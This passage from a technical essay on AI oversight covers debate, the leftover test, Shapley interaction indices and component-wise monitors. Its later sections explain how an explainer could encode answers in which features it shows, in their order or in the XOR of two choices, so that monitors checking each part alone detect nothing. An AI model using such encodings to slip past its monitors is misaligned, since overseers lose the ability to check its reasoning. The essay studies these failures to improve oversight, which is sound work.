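Parcalabescu reports that the selections agree closely with those from an exhaustive search. This is reassuring for documents short enough to search exhaustively. But there are more than a trillion ways to cut a 40-sentence document, and long documents are more likely to contain repeated information.

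### A measurement nobody has made

None of these experiments measured the AFC of a realistic dataset, but the digit experiment came closest. The proof of the precision bound requires κ only for the set of features with which Merlin succeeds, and Wäldchen and colleagues had already searched for the images that contain Merlin's features. Counting such images would be enough to calculate the ratio for that set, which is a lower limit on κ. This wouldn't help an auditor with photographs or long documents, where features rarely recur, but it would provide a figure from real data.

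## Debate and the leftover test, with their counterexamples

In the Merlin-Arthur game, Arthur has to judge each feature by itself. Debate and the leftover test also use an adversary but drop this rule. In a debate, the judge sees features from both sides before deciding. In the leftover test, the adversary receives everything the explainer did not select. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample to each, in which a system performs perfectly although its features carry almost no information about the class.

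### A debate over pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI safety via debate" tests debate on MNIST digits. Both debaters see the image, but the judge doesn't. One debater argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing one non-zero pixel per statement until the judge has four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose one that misleads. The judge is a neural network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels.

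| Pixels | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar may change the claim | Debate, liar must keep to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a strict measure, because the liar won an image if any of the nine false claims worked. Most successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only non-zero pixels. If they could also reveal black pixels, an honest debater could refute "8" by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

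They kept the judge fixed during the debates because training it together with the debaters would have required knowing the right answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. A fixed judge also cannot learn a code.

### A code made of number pairs

In the counterexample to debate, Merlin and Arthur can agree on a strategy in advance. Each input is a pair of consecutive numbers, with the odd number written first. The class is A if the odd number is the smaller one and B if the even number is. With eight inputs, the data are:

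| Class | Inputs |
|---|---|
| A | [1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6], [7, 8] |
| B | [3, 2], [5, 4], [7, 6], [9, 8] |

Each feature is one of the two numbers in an input. The number 4 occurs in [3, 4] and [5, 4], one input from each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries 0 bits about the class. The same is true of every number from 2 to 8. Two different numbers together identify the input and therefore the class, so the information is synergistic, as with XOR.

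Merlin always shows the smaller number. Morgana can show either number or nothing, and Arthur doesn't know who sent what. Among the inputs that fit what he has received, Arthur picks the one with the largest sum. Suppose the input is [3, 4]:

- Merlin shows 3.
- If Morgana shows 4, Arthur knows the whole input and answers A.
- If Morgana shows 3 or nothing, the input could be [3, 2] or [3, 4]. Arthur picks [3, 4], which has the larger sum, and answers A.

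For [5, 4], Merlin shows 4 and Arthur answers B by the same reasoning. Morgana can't mislead him because she can only repeat Merlin's number or complete the pair. The sea-and-sky code would fail in a debate because Morgana could add the sky to Merlin's sea, and Arthur would then receive both sea and sky for boats and for islands.

The numbers at the two ends of the chain, 1 and 9, are informative, although Wäldchen and colleagues write that no feature in this example is. The number 1 occurs only in class A, and 9 only in class B. Merlin never shows 9, because 8 is smaller, but he shows 1 for the input [1, 2]. His features therefore carry an average of 1/8 of a bit here, and 1/(2n) bits with 2n inputs, which is 0.001 bits for 1,000 inputs. Replacing [9, 8] with [1, 8] removes this remaining information, because every number then occurs once in each class. The code still works if Merlin shows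 8 for the new input and Arthur makes two exceptions to his rule, taking a lone 8 to mean [1, 8] and a lone 1 to mean [1, 2].

Arthur makes no mistakes in this debate, so both error rates are 0. In the Merlin-Arthur game, error rates of 0 guarantee a precision of 1 for any finite κ and any α above 0. Here the precision is about 0.5, so that guarantee doesn't hold for debate without further assumptions.

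The code fails if Arthur has to judge each number separately. Apart from the ends of the chain, any number he accepts as evidence gives the right answer for one input and the wrong answer for a neighbouring one. At most two accepted numbers can give the wrong answer for the same input, so Morgana succeeds at least half as often as Merlin. If the two error rates are equal, each is therefore at least 1/3. Arthur can reach this limit by answering A to 2 and 3, B to 5 and 6, and "don't know" to everything else. Of the six inputs made from the numbers 1 to 7, he fails only on [3, 2] and [5, 6].

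### Restrictions on the judge or the data

Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that debate needs stronger restrictions on Arthur's strategy or on the data. One option is a judge who updates correctly on the revealed values but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing them. Kovařík and Carey (2019) model this judge in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* Shown only the number 3, the judge gives each class a probability of 50%, so Merlin's habit does not help the judge identify the class.

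Their debaters also can't repeat a feature, so Morgana would have to reveal the other number, and the judge would see the whole input and get the right answer. But if each input also contained an irrelevant third number, she could reveal that one and leave the judge at 50%.

This is an instance of a general limit. Kovařík and Carey prove that if each debater can reveal N features, the true answer wins whenever the question depends on at most N features, because an honest debater can reveal them all. With N + 1 relevant features, debate can fail badly. Suppose the question is the parity of ten fair bits and each debater has nine turns. If one debater reveals only irrelevant features, the other can reveal at most nine of the bits, so the judge stays at 50%. If the question is whether ten switches are all up, an honest debater can prove that they aren't by revealing one that is down, but needs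 ten turns to prove that they are.

Restricting the data could also exclude the example. Kovařík and Carey study features that are independent once the answer is known. The evidence from such features adds up, as Turing's decibans do, so features worth 0 decibans each are also worth 0 together. Codes made of uninformative features fail too, because any collection of them is equally common in both classes. Morgana can therefore add the feature that Merlin would have shown for the other class. The number pairs violate the independence condition, since 3 always comes with 4 in class A. Most real datasets violate it too, which is why Wäldchen and colleagues avoid assuming independence.

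### The right answer and the reason for it

Research on debate mostly asks whether the judge reaches the right answer, not whether each feature the judge sees explains that answer. The number pairs show that debate can lead the judge to the right answer even when some of those features don't explain it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for an answer is the whole tree of possible arguments, while a debate follows a single path through it. That path is evidence because capable opponents chose it.

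*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks only that step. If each step combines two bits into one, the judge reads log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits.

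Finding the parity of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 such steps, so the judge reads 13 bits. Suppose Alice correctly says that the parity is even, and Bob points to a step in the middle where she combined a 0 and a 1 into a 1. The step is correct, so Alice wins and the judge gets the right answer. But those three bits carry no information about the parity of all 1,024. The judge relies on Bob's failure to find an error, which is good evidence only if Bob could have found an error had Alice made one.

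This is a serious condition, because a debater may be able to construct a false argument whose error the opponent can't find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) address this problem for claims that don't depend too heavily on any small part of the evidence. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do but the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can therefore check one of the papers she calls supportive at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching an error. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In that case, he can object that her argument is too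 sensitive, and she loses. A parity is as sensitive as possible, since changing any bit reverses it.

These newer guarantees don't answer the counterexample, because they concern the verdict, and the verdict on the number pairs is already right every time.

### A classifier for the leftovers

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the adversary is a classifier that predicts the label from the words the generator left out, while another classifier predicts it from the words the generator selected. Training rewards the generator when the selected words predict the label well and the leftover words predict it poorly. A code such as sea and sky usually fails this test, because the boat's hull stays in the leftover and reveals the class. Formally, the uncertainty about the label given the leftover must exceed the uncertainty given the selection by some margin.

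The researchers tested this on sentences about the appearance of beer, with selections of about eight words:

| Selection method | Accuracy from the selection | Accuracy from the leftover |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Generator that receives a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same generator, trained against the second classifier | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the second row, the leftover is almost as useful as the selection, as one would expect from a code. Training against the second classifier made the leftover much less useful and reduced accuracy only slightly. But the second classifier still reached 73.6% using the leftover, far above the 51.3% it reached when nothing was left over, so plenty of evidence remained outside the selection.

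### The word "The"

Wäldchen and colleagues show with four film reviews that even a leftover with no information doesn't prove the selection is informative. This version has the properties they describe:

| Review | Class | Selected | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was good | Positive | good | The movie was |
| The movie was not good | Negative | The … good | movie was not |
| The movie was bad | Negative | bad | The movie was |
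| The movie was not bad | Positive | The … bad | movie was not |

The first classifier can learn that "The" reverses the adjective and so be right every time. But "The" and "good" both occur in the first two reviews, one from each class, so their presence in a review provides 0 bits about its class. Each leftover also occurs once in each class, so the second classifier can only guess. This happens because "not" and the adjective determine the class only together, as in XOR, and each selection separates them.

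Selecting "not good" instead of "The … good" would give the same accuracy from the same number of words, and the second classifier would still do no better than chance. The test therefore doesn't favor the honest selection. Requiring one unbroken phrase wouldn't exclude the code either. The generator could select "good" from "a good film" and "a good" from "not a good film".

Morgana would break this code by selecting "The … good" from the first review. The leftover test has no player like Morgana who tries the code on the wrong review. A restriction on the data would have to rule out words that reverse the meaning of other words, which is unrealistic for text.

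Wäldchen and colleagues say XOR-like relations are especially likely in text, but they don't claim this failure is very likely in practice. They raise it because a theoretical guarantee has to deal with it. They also suggest that a different training objective might solve the problem, since the selected words overlap with informative phrases such as "not good". Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 argument that some methods that add a module with access to the full text, including this one, can't guarantee that they prevent codes.

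The fish-and-fruit code also passes the leftover test. When a picture has only one item, nothing remains after Merlin selects it. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the first classifier is right 99% of the time and the second 50.5%. A bound for this test would therefore also have to include κ.

This table compares the tests on four codes. In the debate column, Arthur knows Merlin's habit, and Morgana chooses after seeing Merlin's feature.

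| Code | Merlin-Arthur game | Debate | Leftover test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea and sky, with a hull or palm tree in the picture | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Number pairs | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Film reviews | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Fish and fruit | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |

The leftover test catches the number pairs because the leftover is always the larger number, and a classifier that uses this fact can work out the class. The test can also catch a code that Morgana mostly misses. If every picture in the first class of the fish-and-fruit data also had a red frame, Merlin could keep showing single fish, and Morgana would still succeed only on the crowded pictures. But the frame would remain in the leftover, so the second classifier would be right every time.

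## Attributing a decision to combinations of features

An overseer who can run the model can also hide parts of the input and see how the output changes. The simplest version hides one feature at a time. Suppose a model has two features and outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Hiding either one lowers the output by 1, so each feature gets a score of 1, and the scores total 2 even though the output is only 1. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use this case to show that such scores need not add up to the output. Hiding one feature at a time also misses redundant evidence, such as the deadline that a contract states twice. To avoid these errors, the overseer has to hide features together as well as one at a time.

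### The Shapley value

Let v(S) be the model's output when it receives only the features in the set S, with the others masked (for example, replaced by a fixed value). Start with every feature masked, reveal them one at a time in a random order, and credit each feature with the change in output when it appears. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With d features in total, that comes to

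φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i.

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that meets these four conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none (efficiency). Interchangeable features get equal scores (symmetry). A feature that never changes the output gets 0 (dummy). If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs (linearity).

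Very different models can have the same Shapley values. Each of the four models in the table takes two yes-or-no features. Both features are 1 in the input, and masking sets a feature to 0. The interaction in the last column is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none).

| Model | v(none) | v(first) | v(second) | v(both) | Shapley value of each feature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
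| Average of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The Shapley values are the same whether the model needs both features, needs either one, or averages them. For XOR, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so both have a Shapley value of 0. Someone who saw only these zeros would think the model ignored its input.

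### The choice of baseline

The XOR scores also depend on the input and on how features are masked. Instead of setting a masked feature to 0, one can average the output over that feature's possible values, here 0 and 1 with equal probability.

| Input to XOR | Masked features | Shapley value of the first | Shapley value of the second | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Set to 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
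| (1, 1) | Averaged out | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | Set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Averaged out | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.5 |

In the third row, the model is a pure XOR, but its scores match those of a model that reads only the first feature. The second feature is already 0, so masking it changes nothing and the interaction is 0. In the last row, the output is 1 when both features are visible and 0.5 otherwise, so each feature gets 0.25 and the interaction is 0.5.

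*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three ways to mask a feature: inserting a fixed value, averaging over values drawn without regard to the visible features, and averaging over values that are likely given the visible features. The last two give the same result only if the features are independent. The third can give credit to a feature the model never uses, as happened with body mass index in the mortality model.

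They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. I would add that a score of 0 from a single fixed baseline is very weak evidence that two features don't interact, because the input may happen to match the baseline.

### Dividing the output among groups

The interaction in these tables is the simplest case of a discrete derivative. For a group S, when the features in another set T are already visible, it is

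Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S

For a pair, this is how much the effect of one feature changes when the other becomes visible. If T is empty, it is called the Möbius coefficient or Harsanyi dividend of the group, written m(S). The dividends split the output completely, because v(S) is always the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S, including S itself.

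For XOR at (1, 1) with masked features set to 0, the dividends are 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair, which add up to the output of 0. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group:

φᵢ = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over all groups S that contain i

Each XOR feature therefore gets 1 − 2/2 = 0, and each AND feature gets 1/2. The equal division makes different models look alike.

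The full list of dividends loses no information, but it is rarely readable, since twenty features form more than a million groups. The dividends can also be large and cancel out. One example is the parity of ten bits, all equal to 1, with masked bits set to 0. The output is always 0 or 1, but all 1,023 groups have a non-zero dividend, and the dividend of the whole group is −512.

### Four indices for small groups

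Most interaction indices therefore score only groups up to a chosen size, often pairs. They differ in how they treat the effects of larger groups.

The Shapley interaction index averages the discrete derivative of a group over all sets of other features. Under its recursive rule, a pair's score is the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values. Those already add up to the whole output, so adding the pair scores violates efficiency, the requirement that all scores sum to the output.

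*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores efficiency and replaces the recursive rule with a condition called interaction distribution. This condition keeps the effects of larger groups out of the score of any group below the size limit. When the limit is two, a single feature gets only what it contributes alone, and the pairs share the effects of all larger groups.

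In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) consider both extra rules less natural than the original four conditions. Their Faithful Shapley index treats the scores as a simplified model of v, chosen so that the sum of the scores of all groups within S is as close as possible to v(S), on a weighted average over all S.

n-Shapley values, which *SHAP-IQ* (2023) also covers, start from the Shapley interaction index and correct the smaller groups. For pairs, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from each of its two members, which restores efficiency.

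All four indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition. An AND of four features, all present and with a baseline of 0, separates them:

| Index, limited to pairs | Efficiency | What else fixes the scores | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | Recursive rule | 0.25 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Larger effects go to pairs | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
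| Faithful Shapley | Yes | Best weighted fit to v | −0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
| n-Shapley | Yes | Correction of the first index | −0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |

The first index's scores add up to three times the output being explained. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise it for amplifying interactions in this way, and for sometimes giving them what looks like the wrong sign. Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor favours the largest groups it scores at the expense of smaller ones. But their own index gives every feature a negative score here, although no feature ever lowers the output.

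None of these pair scores describes the model well. When three of the four features are visible, the output is 0, but the relevant scores add up to 0.3 for Faithful Shapley and 0.5 for Shapley-Taylor. With a size limit of four, the three efficient indices all equal the dividends and give a single score of 1 to the whole group. The choice among them therefore matters most when the limit is too low for the model.

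### Leaks into single-feature scores

For models with smooth outputs, gradients can replace masking. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline to the input and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way. Integrated Hessians applies this procedure twice, first to score a feature and then to find which features that score depends on.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, argue that methods built this way leak interactions into the scores of single features. Their example is the function x₁ + x₁x₂². With a baseline of 0, only the first term belongs to x₁ alone, and the second is pure interaction. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 10, and their formulas give:

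| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 10, so checking the total would not reveal the leak. Integrated Hessians credits x₂ alone with 4, even though x₂ has no effect when x₁ is 0, and an overseer would see less than half of the interaction.

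The argument is sound for this baseline, but what a feature does alone always depends on the baseline. If the baseline for x₁ were 1, raising x₂ from 0 to 3 without changing x₁ would raise the output from 1 to 10, and the whole increase of 9 would be attributed to x₂.

Baniecki and colleagues propose keeping one feature fixed and computing how the others affect its score. With integrated gradients, this gives 1 to x₁ alone and 0 to x₂ alone, and splits the interaction into 3 for the influence of x₂ on the score of x₁ and 6 for the influence of x₁ on the score of x₂. The approach also works with attribution methods for which second derivatives are useless. In standard ReLU networks, those derivatives are 0 almost everywhere because the output is made up of linear pieces.

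### The cost of exact scores

Computing exact scores generally requires v(S) for all 2^d sets of features, which means 1,024 model calls for 10 features, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100.

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) makes the arithmetic after those calls much faster. It computes exact Faithful Shapley scores for 20 features in under ten seconds, without assuming anything about the model, but it still needs the million outputs. In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), switching off each set of attention heads in a language model and measuring the model's accuracy took 1.7 seconds. At that rate, a million sets would take about three weeks.

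Language models add another difficulty, because their answers are often random samples. Naudot and colleagues show that the scores then need not add up as efficiency requires, since the same set of features can produce different outputs each time it is used. Storing the first output for each set and reusing it restores efficiency, but the scores can still be noisy because each stored output is a single random draw.

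### Searching for a few large interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reduce the number of calls by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They write the output as a weighted sum of parities:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|, summed over all groups T

The factor after F(T) is +1 if S contains an even number of the group's features and −1 if it contains an odd number. The weight F(T) is called a Fourier coefficient. Every function v has this form, with 2^d weights. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to 0 and that the large ones belong to small groups. It finds the large ones in three steps:

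1. It picks masks in a pattern that sorts the weights into 256 bins. The outputs for these masks reveal the sum of the weights in each bin.
2. It repeats this with certain features switched between visible and masked. Each switch flips the signs of some weights. If a bin contains only one large weight, the sequence of flips identifies its group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.
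3. It subtracts the weights it has found. This can leave a single large weight in other bins, so it tries those again.

At this setting, SPEX made 16,128 model calls for inputs with 8 to 11 features and 43,008 for inputs with about 1,000 to 2,000. Evaluating every set of features takes fewer calls than SPEX for inputs with up to 14 features, but would take 2^1000 calls for an input with 1,000.

Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting the model's output for 10,000 random masks per input. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores only single features:

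| Task and number of features | Single features, R² | SPEX, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64 to 127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, 1,024 to 2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 64 to 127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP (questions about a paragraph), 256 to 511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Interactions between features clearly matter in these tasks, but much of the models' behaviour on long inputs remains unexplained. Scoring every pair of features is feasible on shorter inputs, where it was about as accurate as SPEX (0.59 against 0.57 on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences).

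In one SPEX case study, Llama 3.2 3B answered a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. It was correct only 11.8% of the time. The last sentence of the prompt warned that pulling the lever might cause strain. Ordinary Shapley estimates gave many words around "pulling" and "lever" positive scores, whereas SPEX gave many words in that sentence negative ones. The SPEX scores suggested that deleting the sentence would raise accuracy, and it did, to 20.8%. This test covers only one prompt, but few studies of explanations check a prediction so directly.

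### Learning a stand-in for the model

Butler and colleagues noticed that when a group of words interacts in a language model, smaller groups of those words usually interact too, such as pairs within a group of three. ProxySPEX uses this pattern by training boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from which words are masked, then reading the interactions from the trees. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls.

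The evidence for this hierarchy comes from 20 samples of film reviews and of captioned images. For the most important groups, over 80% of the subgroups with one feature fewer were also important. However, Butler and colleagues found these groups with SPEX, which searches for groups of up to about five features, so the result can't rule out larger interactions that occur without smaller ones.

The researchers also applied ProxySPEX to 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5,000 random sets of heads, and then removed the heads that seemed least useful. The pruned model answered more history questions correctly than one pruned by single-head scores, so accounting for interactions among heads helped in choosing which ones to remove.

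*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but then corrects the result by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than both ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an estimator based on regression. One explanation of an image and its caption took 2,048 model calls.

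The correction works best for single features and pairs. For groups of k features out of n, its variance can grow like n^(k−1) divided by the number of calls. With 100 features, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 100 million for groups of five. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

Tensor networks instead store the 2ⁿ values of v as a chain or tree of small linked tables, which is possible if the links can stay small (low rank). Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, 2026) fit such a network to the model and compute the scores from it. They scale the other features by a common factor t. Sets of size s then contribute in proportion to tˢ, so a few values of t are enough to separate the sizes.

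Scoring a pair among 20 features takes 76 evaluations of the network, plus the model outputs needed to fit the network. The method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at comparable accuracy. If the network is off by at most ε for every set of features, the error is at most 2ε for a Shapley value, 4ε for a pair's score and 2ᵏε for the score of a group of k features.

### Interactions that escape the search

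Most of these shortcuts fail on the parity of ten bits, for reasons that depend on the baseline. Suppose first that all ten bits are 1 and masking sets a bit to 0. Apart from a constant, the output then has a single Fourier coefficient. It is large, but it belongs to a group of ten features, which is too many for SPEX to detect at its usual setting. Decision trees fail because they choose one feature at a time, and no single feature improves the prediction. Butler and colleagues confirmed a milder version of this problem in simulations, where their trees did poorly on a sum of ten parities of five features each.

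A tensor network can represent this parity easily, because each table only has to pass on whether the count so far is odd or even. But learning the parity from a limited number of outputs is difficult, and the error bound for a group of ten features is 1,024 times the network's worst error.

If masked bits are averaged out and the parity is odd, the output is 1 when all ten bits are visible and 0.5 otherwise. This spreads the interaction over 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each smaller than 0.0005. A random mask that keeps each feature with probability one half leaves all ten visible about once in 1,024 tries.

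A high R² does not rule this out. For example, a model's output might rise by 0.5 if one ordinary feature is visible, and by another 0.5 if ten others are all visible. An explanation that includes only the ordinary feature has an R² of 0.996 on random masks, yet misses half of the increase on the actual input.

Many moderate interactions cause a different problem for SPEX. If thousands of weights are large, nearly every bin contains several of them, so SPEX can no longer use the sign flips to identify any one group.

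Hiding one feature at a time does better here. Starting from the full input, it finds all ten parity bits in eleven calls with either baseline. It can't show which of the features it finds belong together, but it needs few enough calls to run alongside the other methods.

### What an index leaves open

Even an exact index measures only how a model's output changes on masked inputs, not whether the features carry information about the true answer. This is true for interactions as well as single features. In the suppressor example, the best model adds X₁ and X₂, so their interaction is 0 with a fixed baseline, even though their information about the answer is synergistic. Conversely, if a model outputs the AND of two coin flips unrelated to the answer, their interaction is 1 but they carry 0 bits of information about the answer.

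The sign of an index can mislead in the same way, since a negative interaction can occur with synergy as well as redundancy. XOR, the standard example of synergy, has an interaction of −2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of 0. Kang and colleagues plausibly read negative interactions between parts of a dog in a photograph as redundancy, but that reading doesn't hold for every negative interaction.

Applying an index to a predictor also cannot reveal whether a selector used the features as a code. In the boat and island pictures, the predictor gives "boat" a probability of 0.5 with nothing shown and 1 with the sea shown. The index attributes the full increase of 0.5 to the sea, the same score a hull would get if it were shown instead. That score is correct because the sea does determine the predictor's output.

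Masking the original picture before it reaches the selector reveals more. If the selector recognises boats by their hulls, hiding the hull changes the final answer, so the hull gets credit even though the explanation never shows it. That result is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove there is a code, because an honest selector may also use the surroundings to locate the evidence.

The choice of v determines what the scores measure. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) defines v(S) as the expected outcome in a causal model when someone sets the features in S to given values. The causal graph can make many sets equivalent, which reduces the number of evaluations from 2^d to as few as d. These scores measure effects on the outcome itself, if the causal model is right, but they don't show how an AI system reached its decision.

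## Monitors that inspect one component at a time

Searching for interactions can take thousands of model calls for a single input. An overseer who monitors a system continuously needs a method that takes less computation, such as a component-wise monitor, which scores each feature, step or part by itself. One example is a set of alarms on a network's internal features, where each alarm goes off when its feature is too active. Another is a reviewer who reads a system's reasoning one step at a time and marks each step as normal or odd without seeing the others. A linear probe, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, is a borderline case. It reads all the activations at once, but each one's contribution doesn't depend on the others.

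### What single scores lose

Suppose one record in 100 is bad and every record has 100 steps. Each step looks odd 60% of the time in a bad record and 40% of the time in a good one, independently of the other steps. One odd step raises the probability that a record is bad from 1% to only about 1.5%, which is too low to justify an alarm. Lowering the threshold so that a single odd step triggers the alarm would be useless, because it would flag practically every record.

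Adding up the scores recovers the signal. Suppose each score is a calibrated probability, so that 1.5% of the steps with a score of 1.5% really come from bad records. Let L₀ be the logarithm of the starting odds and Lᵢ the logarithm of the odds after seeing only step i. The log-odds for the whole record are then

L = L₀ + Σ (Lᵢ − L₀)

The subtraction matters because every score already includes the starting odds, so a plain sum would count them 100 times. A record with 60 odd steps and 40 normal ones has final odds of 1.5²⁰ to 99, or about 34 to 1. In 10,000 records, an overseer who flags every record with a final probability above 50% catches 82 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags about nine of the 9,900 good ones, or 0.09%.

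Parity is a much worse case for these monitors. Suppose a record has ten independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is bad if an odd number of them are 1. Half of all records are bad, and learning the value of any one feature doesn't change that probability. A calibrated score based on one feature is therefore always 0.5. A rule that receives only these ten scores gets the same input for every record, so it must give every record the same verdict. This is true whether the rule is a simple sum or a large neural network, and more data doesn't help.

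The features still determine the answer, but the monitor loses that information when it replaces each value with an estimate of how likely the record is to be bad. If it passed on the values instead, a later stage could compute the parity. It is therefore safer to score a component on its own properties, such as whether a prompt is a request for something harmful, than on what it implies about the final verdict.

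A selection code signals the answer through which features the explainer shows, such as sea for boats and sky for islands. Even checking all the shown values together can then fail, because the values carry no information. The monitor has to treat the explainer's choice of features as another component and test whether it encodes the answer.

An explainer can convey information through the order of features as well as through which ones it shows. If it always shows the same ten features but varies their order, the 3.6 million possible orders can carry up to 21.8 bits. It can also encode the class in the XOR of two choices. Suppose the explainer always shows half of the sea and half of the sky, taking both from the same side of the picture for boats and from opposite sides for islands. If it picks the side of the sea at random, neither choice alone predicts the class, so a monitor that tests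 each choice separately finds nothing.

### The cost of testing combinations

A monitor can test groups of features instead, but it misses parities of groups larger than those it tests. The table shows how long this takes for 10,000 yes-or-no features, assuming a computer that tests a million groups per second. The last column gives the number of labelled examples needed for a 90% chance of finding the one group whose parity is assumed to match the label 60% of the time.

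| Group size | Number of groups | Computing time | False alarms at the 5% level | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds | 500 | 800 |
| 2 | 50 million | 50 seconds | 2.5 million | 1,300 |
| 3 | 167 billion | 46 hours | 8.3 billion | 1,800 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10³³ | 9 × 10¹⁹ years | 1.4 × 10³² | 4,600 |

The false alarms come from multiple testing. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about one in 20 uninformative groups, so testing 50 million pairs produces about 2.5 million false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which the last column includes, divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of one in a billion for pairs. An overseer who knew in advance which group to test would need about 210 examples.

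Going from single features to groups of ten therefore takes only about six times as many examples. The main obstacle is computing time, which is even worse for the full partial information decomposition. One workaround Riedl and Rosas list is to decompose small subsets, such as all triplets, and combine the results, but this misses a parity of four features.

If every label is correct, a search can avoid testing every group by using Gaussian elimination. Each example gives an equation for whether the sum of certain unknowns is odd or even, and elimination easily solves 10,000 such equations. But if 10% of the labels are wrong, elimination fails because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. A sum of m equations is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8ᵐ, which is 55% for ten equations and 50.0007% for 50. Solving for thousands of unknowns requires adding far more than 50.

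Searching step by step doesn't work either, because a group with nine of the ten right features matches the label only half the time, just as often as a random group does. Riedl and Rosas describe the same difficulty for neural networks. Single inputs carry almost no information about such a target, so the gradients that guide training are nearly zero at first, and the network learns other things before it learns the combination.

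Computer scientists have long believed that learning a parity from noisy examples is hard, and some cryptographic schemes rely on that difficulty. They believe it because no one has found a fast algorithm, but no one has proved that the problem is hard.

### Why a weighted sum can't compute XOR

Suppose a probe answers "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c is positive, where a and b are features with values 0 or 1. To compute XOR it must satisfy four conditions:

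- It answers "no" when both features are 0, so c is negative.
- It answers "yes" when only a is 1, so w₁ + c is positive.
- It answers "yes" when only b is 1, so w₂ + c is positive.
- It answers "no" when both are 1, so w₁ + w₂ + c is negative.

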